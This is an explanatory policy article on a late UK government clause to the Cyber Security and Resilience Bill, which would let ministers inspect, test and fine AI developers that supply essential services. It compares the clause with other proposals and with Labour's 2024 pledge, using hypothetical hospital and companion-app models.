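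Government testing would matter most to the campaign because it comes closest to a legal right to see models, which the Institute has never had. But a power for ministers would not give the Institute its own Act or protect it from closure, and ministers could decide not to use it. Testing would also not necessarily happen before release, because a company that first comes within the rules by supplying an essential service will usually have its model in use already.

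The AI provisions would not take effect as soon as the bill became law. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government had planned to phase in the rest of the bill's duties in the same way, after consulting on the technical thresholds. A developer's position would hardly change until ministers made regulations, which could settle which companies the rules cover, what counts as an AI incident, how quickly a company must respond and whether it can appeal.

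Smith says that politicians could sanction companies that do not comply. The bill as introduced set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for the most serious breaches of its ordinary duties. If ministers applied the same limit to AI developers, a company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million. This is less than half of the maximum in ControlAI's draft bill on superintelligence, but enough to make a company take a request for access seriously.

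At the same time, the government announced another change, which according to Telecompaper would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This should reassure developers who worry about where their confidential information might end up. It could also make cooperation harder with Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which have their own AI safety institutes.

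### Broad powers with little scrutiny

Smith accepts that AI carries real risks and that the government has a role in reducing them, but objects to how ministers went about it. They tabled the clause at the last stage when members could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it.

The bill's timetable supports this complaint. The Commons committee examined the bill in February, when it did not contain this clause. In the Lords, the Constitution Committee reported on the bill on 1 July, and the Delegated Powers Committee, which checks whether bills give ministers too much power to make rules, reported on 21 July. Both reports came about three months before the clause existed. Grand Committee had also met before ministers tabled the clause.

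The government had handled its August amendments on risky vendors better. It published them about a week before Grand Committee began, so peers had time to examine them in detail. On 25 August it also gave the Lords a supplementary memorandum on the bill's delegated powers. The government could therefore add significant powers after the bill had left the Commons and still allow for scrutiny.

Some peers had worried about delegated powers even before October. Clement-Jones proposed removing a power that would let ministers use regulations to change how they consult on codes of practice and how Parliament scrutinises those codes. His amendment responded to a recommendation from the Delegated Powers Committee (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). The AI clause would leave even more to regulations.

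Ministers can reply that they announced their intentions on 12 October, that peers had been asking for rules on AI for weeks, and that companies will be able to comment before any regulations take effect. The last point is the most persuasive, because the details of the regulations will matter more to companies than the clause will. But consultation is no substitute for a committee that can change the text of a law, because ministers are free to ignore the advice that companies and campaigners give them.

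The late timing was also bad for supporters of regulation. A committee would have given them several days, which they could have used to argue for a fixed role for the Institute, a deadline for the first regulations or a duty to test models before release. The industry can also attack a late clause as rushed, and companies could use that argument again when ministers consult on the regulations.

Smith also worries that regulation will slow British access to the best models. The clause is less likely to cause delays than a compulsory test before release, because companies would not need permission to launch a model. Still, a developer might refuse to supply hospitals or energy companies to avoid inspection. Ministers could reduce that risk by stating in the regulations when they will use the powers and how they will protect a company's secrets.

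### The bill's progress from October to 6 December

The Lords had finished its main work on the bill by 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments. MPs deal only with those amendments at this stage, and usually have a few hours at most. The Commons sent back amendments of its own, which the Lords was due to consider on 7 December, Business Quarter reports.

On 6 December, then, the CSR Bill was not yet law, because the two Houses had still to agree on its text.

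Business Quarter's account of 28 November covers the duty to tell customers about incidents, but does not mention AI or give any voting figures. The AI clause is unlikely to have caused the disagreement between the two Houses. Ministers had proposed it and had a majority in the Commons, and the peers most interested in AI wanted stronger rules, so they had little reason to remove the only ones available. The Lords also normally accepts government amendments without a vote unless someone insists on one.

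### Comparing the clause with Labour's pledge

The October clause would allow ministers to regulate some of the companies Labour had in mind in 2024, but based on the customers they supply rather than how powerful their models are.

A frontier developer might sell its newest model directly to a hospital trust, which would use it to decide which patients a specialist should see first. Hospitals provide an essential service, so the developer might well be a critical supplier if a failure would be serious enough. If the model malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it, ministers could use the clause to inspect the company, test the model and demand changes to the company's own testing. The Institute currently has no right to do any of these things.

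Under the bill, a hospital could have been using an AI model for months before ministers stepped in, and they would be acting to protect the hospital. The same model might also help somebody make a biological weapon, but it isn't clear that officials could test for that separate danger under a law about the security of essential services. Labour's pledge would cover it whoever the model's customers were.

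Another company might have a more capable model and sell it only to the public, through an app that offers companionship and general advice. The model might be better at hacking than the one in the hospital, and millions of people might talk to it every day, but the company would probably fall outside the clause because it does not supply an essential service such as a hospital, energy company or data centre. If a user used the model to attack a water company, the water company would have to report the attack, but the developer would still have no clear duty to show the model to anybody.

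The table shows how the main proposals would apply to both examples, assuming that both models are among the most powerful in the world and run on American servers.

| Proposal | Model sold to the hospital | Model in the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| CSR Bill as introduced | Covered if a regulator designates the developer as a critical supplier | Not covered |
| Sobel's new clause 12 | Shutdown powers of little use against foreign servers | The same |
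| Kidron's red lines | Approval by the Institute before release in the UK | The same |
| Shutdown powers in the Lords version | Developer must prepare for an emergency order | The same, if enough people in the UK use it |
| Government's October clause | Inspection, testing and sanctions possible | Probably not covered |
| Labour's 2024 pledge | Covered | Covered |

Few frontier developers are likely to be exactly like the companion app company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell to so many businesses that each probably has a customer somewhere in British energy, health or transport. Whether that would be enough depends on how ministers write the regulations. If supplying one model brought the whole company within the rules, officials could also ask about its other models, including unreleased ones. If the rules covered only the model the customer used, a developer could keep its most dangerous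 work outside them by selling hospitals an older version.

The clause could also affect companies that Labour never meant to regulate. A small firm whose AI system controls pumps for several water companies might be a critical supplier, even if its model was far less capable than frontier models. That is reasonable in a law about water supplies, but it shows that the clause and the 2024 promise have different purposes.

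Ministers might be able to regulate the companion app without a new Act. The CSR Bill lets them add new "essential activities" to the regime by regulation, and peers had already proposed using this power for supermarkets, the space sector and political parties. Ministers could try to add the supply of frontier AI, but they would have to show that it was essential to the economy or to daily life. That would be easier for a model that thousands of businesses rely on than for one that people use mainly for companionship.
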